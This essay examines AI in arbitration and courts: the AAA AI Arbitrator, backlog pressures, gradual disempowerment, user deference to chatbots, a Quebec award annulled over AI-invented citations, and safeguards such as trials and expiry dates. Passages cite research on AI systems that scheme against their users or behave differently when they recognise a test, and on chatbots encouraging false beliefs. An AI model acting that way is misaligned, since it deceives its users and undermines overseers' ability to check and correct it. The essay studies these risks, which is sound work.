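The AI arbitrator handles only construction disputes between two parties who both agree to use it and rely on documents alone. The limit to documents excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is credible. The association trained the arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a process in which the parties submit their claims and evidence, and the AI writes summaries for them to correct. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts the decision, or award. A human arbitrator reviews this work, changes it if necessary and issues the award. The parties never see the AI's analysis or draft, so they can't tell how much the human changed. The association reports that cases take 20–25% less time and cost 35–45% less,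 but gives no error rate.

The American Arbitration Association says in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* that the tool is "initially" for such cases. The lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, in Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025), think the tool is suitable because its scope is narrow. They also expect interest in extending it to other fields with repetitive disputes, such as supply chains, if it proves fast, cheap and acceptable to users.

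Success with simple disputes is weak evidence about harder ones. Suppose the AI gets 3% of documents-only cases wrong and human arbitrators get 6% wrong, but that the figures are 15% and 8% when witnesses contradict each other. If the association handles 1,000 cases of each kind, the number of mistakes is:

AI: 30 + 150 = 180

human arbitrators: 60 + 80 = 140

If an association measured just the documents-only cases, it would believe that the AI halved the number of mistakes, but using the AI for every case would increase them.

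In the association's defence, a careful institution would start with small, voluntary and supervised use to learn what a system can do, and the association still limits the tool to the original kind of case. Bates and Torres-Fowler also point out that few other fields have so many past cases decided on documents alone, which makes the tool harder to copy elsewhere. A less careful supplier might still build a similar tool without such data.

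However, the association also uses the same technology in its Resolution Simulator, which predicts how an arbitrator might analyse a dispute before anyone files a claim. The prediction isn't binding, but if a builder abandons a good claim because the simulator predicts it will fail, the AI has in effect decided the case. No human arbitrator will see it, and nobody will discover the mistake. An institution can guard against this kind of expansion by testing and approving each new use separately, including uses that are officially only advice.

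### Cheap decisions and long queues

Courts are under pressure to decide cases faster. In *JudgeGPT*, Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) link Brazil's lead in court AI to one of the world's highest litigation rates, and say that large caseloads also helped drive adoption in China. American courts have been more cautious, partly because of bad experiences with risk scores and invented citations. This comparison is consistent with the idea that long queues lead to automation, but Brazil and China also run their courts more centrally than the United States does, which makes any new technology easier to introduce.

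Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, predicts that machines will at first decide routine cases only when the parties agree, but that acceptance "will rapidly become automatic" once people see how much faster and cheaper machines are. He warns that courts with backlogs may not ask whether a machine suits the type of case. In his August lecture he added that a judge who receives 1,000 machine recommendations will inevitably end up approving them because of economic and time pressure. These warnings are predictions, but they deserve some weight because Vos is an enthusiast who thinks that judges and lawyers have no choice but to embrace AI.

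Suppliers compete for this work. Bates and Torres-Fowler think other arbitration bodies will imitate the American association's tool or try to improve on it. In September 2026, Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* reported that the association's chief executive, a former chief justice of Michigan, was joining the AI company Clio to run its business with courts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how people could lose control of AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. The argument concerns companies and armies, but a court could similarly let AI summarise files one year, draft rulings the next, and then cut the time judges have to read the drafts.

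Unlike a company, a court doesn't go bankrupt if it keeps its human judges. But slow justice also does harm. Vos notes that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, each within 24 hours, and resolves 90% of them without human intervention. No country could train enough judges to hear them all, so without automation most of those buyers and sellers would get no decision.

The safeguard is to keep the human alternative usable. If someone can have a machine's ruling today or a judge's ruling in two years, choosing the machine reflects the wait rather than their opinion of the machine. If a government cuts the number of judges and then cites the popularity of the AI option, that popularity would be an effect of the cuts.

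### When nobody is left to take a decision back

An institution can reverse a delegation only if it still has people who can do the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that employers and workers will invest less in human skills once they expect AI to take over a task, which makes the takeover more likely even before the AI is ready. Suppose an agency has 100 officials, a tenth of those remaining leave each year, and it stops recruiting because it expects to automate:

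officials left after 5 years = 100 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 59

officials left after 10 years = 100 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35

The agency can lose its officials without anyone deciding to get rid of them. If the AI starts performing badly in the tenth year, the agency will have a third of the staff it once needed, and training more will take time. Small cases may also be where new arbitrators learn the job, so automating them could leave fewer people able to take on large ones. This is conjecture, since it is too early to see how years of automation affect the skills of judges and arbitrators.

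The people who remain may check less. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience*, a 2026 study by the American Arbitration Association and the legal AI company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it more than those who don't. Experience may have shown them that it works, or they may have been more willing to use it because they already trusted it. The association sells an AI service, so it has an interest in the result.

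If trust grows with use, testing a system only at launch isn't enough. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that only gives advice gains power as its user stops second-guessing it. Suppose an AI adviser is wrong in 60 of 1,000 cases. A judge who checks 80% of its recommendations, and catches every mistake among them, would miss about 12. If the judge checks only 20% a year later, about 48 mistakes would remain, even though the software hasn't changed.

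Losing a skill to a machine reduces our control when we need that skill to notice the machine's mistakes. Judging cases is such a skill, unlike navigating by the stars, which people can lose without being worse off if satellite navigation works. A court could preserve this skill by having humans decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers, which would also let the court compare human and AI decisions over time.

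### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit and colleagues extend the concern beyond courts to governments, economies and cultures. They argue that these serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour. A government that wants to collect unlawful debts, for example, has traditionally needed officials to send the letters and judges to enforce the debts, and some of these people may refuse. If AI does this work, the government no longer depends on their cooperation. The researchers fear that many such changes, each too small to cause alarm, could leave humanity permanently unable to influence its own future.

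In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this theory includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and a trend can reverse. Jedlička borrows a comparison from the history of weapons, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

There are signs of such resistance. A court in Quebec has annulled an arbitrator's award because he relied on AI to write it, and two thirds of the respondents in the Global Dialogues survey would never let AI decide the rules everyone lives under. But resistance can come too late to prevent much of the harm. Robodebt was under heavy criticism by the end of 2016 and continued for another three years. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate Jedlička's objection. They expect companies that grow rich by replacing people to use their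 money to influence politicians and public opinion, which would weaken the opposition. Both sides are making forecasts, and Jedlička is right that the outcome isn't inevitable.

### Chatbot users who hand over their judgment

The evidence about individuals is better. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where both lead researchers worked at the time. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't reflect their values. In some, people asked whether their partner was abusive and accepted Claude's verdict. In others, people sent messages written by Claude without changing them.

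The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software. Signs that the harm had happened were rarer. For example, 0.018% of conversations contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. Usually the sign was that the user said they regretted it. The true figure is probably higher, since people may regret a message without telling the chatbot.

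Users gave these risky conversations more approval than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Training models on user approval may therefore teach them to encourage deference. The same could happen to an algorithmic judge if its supplier measured success by customer satisfaction.

The researchers distinguish deference from harm, because someone can reasonably defer to good advice. A reader who commented on *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, Anthropic's post about the study, objected that good advice might also weaken people's habit of deciding for themselves, and that the study's rates wouldn't include such cases. The study also can't show that institutions will behave as these users did, because a court has procedures and opposing lawyers that someone asking a chatbot about a breakup doesn't have.

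### When AI developers should defer to AI

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt considers an extreme form of delegation, in which AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing the risks and choosing the strategy. He thinks competition will make it increasingly hard not to defer. Deferring in a rush "poses huge risks", and he would much rather buy more time. But if developers can't, he thinks full deference may be their best option.

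Greenblatt sets two main conditions for deferring to AI systems. They must not be scheming, which means secretly working against the people who use them, and they must do good work on tasks that humans can't easily check, such as deciding which risks matter most. He would defer to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. He hopes the first systems would help make later ones more trustworthy. He is fairly confident that something like this is possible but unsure how hard it is. Humans would keep control over long-term questions of value, such as how the world should be governed.

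He points out that tests can also mislead if an AI recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Courts will probably worry less about scheming than about ordinary mistakes, but they face a milder version of this problem if a supplier tunes its system to do well on a known set of test cases.

Greenblatt also discusses deferring to AI task by task. A court might do this by trusting AI to calculate a deadline while a judge still decides who is telling the truth. He worries about delay as well as haste, because developers might keep building more powerful systems while putting off the work of finding out when to trust them. A court that bans AI and never tests it makes a similar mistake if its judges keep using chatbots privately.

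### The cost of waiting

The case for AI judges rests on comparing them with human judges, so they don't have to be perfect. The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that if software can regularly beat human judges in contests to write persuasive opinions, and is secure against hacking, we should in principle accept it as a judge. On this view, we should compare results, since we don't know what goes on in a human judge's head either. Vos likewise warns against "illogically holding AI to a different standard". *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026) summarises an article by Zoe McCallum that goes further, arguing that humans are far more biased than AI and that the time of day doesn't affect AI's rulings.

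The remark about the time of day may refer to the Israeli parole study, which is doubtful evidence. The inconsistency of asylum judges is better evidence for the same point. A persuasive opinion can pass Volokh's test and still reach the wrong result, and language models are very good at writing persuasively. Matching the average judge is also too low a standard if the system's mistakes fall mainly on one group, or if everyone who appeals gets the same mistake again.

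Volokh is right, though, that keeping human decision-makers does harm when an AI would decide better. Suppose an agency's officials make 1,000 wrong decisions a year. An AI system would make either 600 or 2,000, and the agency doesn't know which. The table shows how many wrong decisions to expect over five years if the AI has a 70% or a 99% chance of being the better option.

| What the agency does | 70% chance | 99% chance |
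|---|---|---|
| Keeps the officials | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Gives the AI every case for good | 5,100 | 3,070 |
| Gives it a tenth of cases for a year, then picks the better option for all | 3,880 | 3,380 |
| Gives it every case for a year, then picks the better option | 3,900 | 3,030 |

Refusing ever to try the AI leads to many extra wrong decisions in both columns. If the AI is almost certainly better, a cautious trial also leads to about 350 more wrong decisions than using the AI for every case immediately. When the agency is less sure, being able to reverse the choice matters most. Delegating every case permanently then leads to 1,200 more wrong decisions than delegating every case for a year and reviewing the result.

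The last row is based on the generous assumptions that the agency will learn within a year which option is better, even though no official has decided any cases for comparison, and that it will have kept its officials. A small trial makes it much easier to compare the options and keep the officials, which is a good reason to prefer a trial unless the evidence for the AI is already very strong.

### Consent, trials, error rates, appeals and expiry dates

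Vos's main condition for AI judges is that nobody should lose the right to a human judge without fully informed consent. He thinks courts would also need new legislation. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and he doubts that a machine could ever be one, though others disagree. A judge is also a person's last chance to challenge a decision by the government, which may itself have used AI.

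Consent to an AI judge is strongest between two companies with lawyers. It is weaker if a customer agrees in the small print years before any dispute, or if a defendant in jail would otherwise have to wait months for a human judge. Even willing parties can't give informed consent to a system with no published error rate. Consent also protects only the people who give it, so a tribunal like Objection could rule on a journalist's story at somebody else's request.

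Trial periods and published error rates can supply the missing information, but they need more cases than one might expect. If a system has a true error rate of 1%, the chance that it gets 300 cases in a row right is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even a perfect record in 300 cases only just rules out an error rate above 1%, by the usual statistical standard. The trial would need about 3,000 cases to show the same for a minority that brings a tenth of them. In many arbitrations, nobody can say for certain what the right answer was. For those, the association could give the same files to several human arbitrators and check whether the AI disagrees with them more often than they disagree with each other.

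A low appeal rate is a poor measure of accuracy. Mystal cites reports that litigants in China accept 98% of AI rulings without appealing, but people may accept a wrong ruling because an appeal is expensive or seems hopeless. Arbitration awards can also be challenged only on narrow grounds. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that an AI tool had invented every legal citation in a Quebec award. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026, the first publicly reported annulment of its kind, and said that AI may assist an arbitrator but must not drive the decision. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains that the court annulled the award because the arbitrator had delegated his authority, and that an error of law would not have been enough.

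The invented citations revealed this arbitrator's reliance on AI. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance without such obvious signs. As models stop inventing cases, an arbitrator who signs whatever the AI writes will be harder to catch, even if the reasoning is wrong. An appeal therefore protects people only if somebody decides the case afresh. Vos asks whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge. This would be a strong safeguard if the judge had enough time for it. Otherwise it would be human-washing, making an AI's decision look like a human's.

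Broader promises of human control face the same difficulty. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Such an agreement would need to define what control requires in practice, because a judge who approves 1,000 recommendations in a week is formally in control of every one.

An expiry date is a less familiar limit. A legislature could authorise an algorithmic judge for one type of case for three years, after which its authority would lapse unless the agency showed with fresh data that it still did better than humans. This would put the burden of proof on the system's supporters rather than on the people it harmed. But a legislature will find it very hard to let the authority lapse if no one else can do the work, so the law would also have to require the agency to keep enough trained officials to take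 over.
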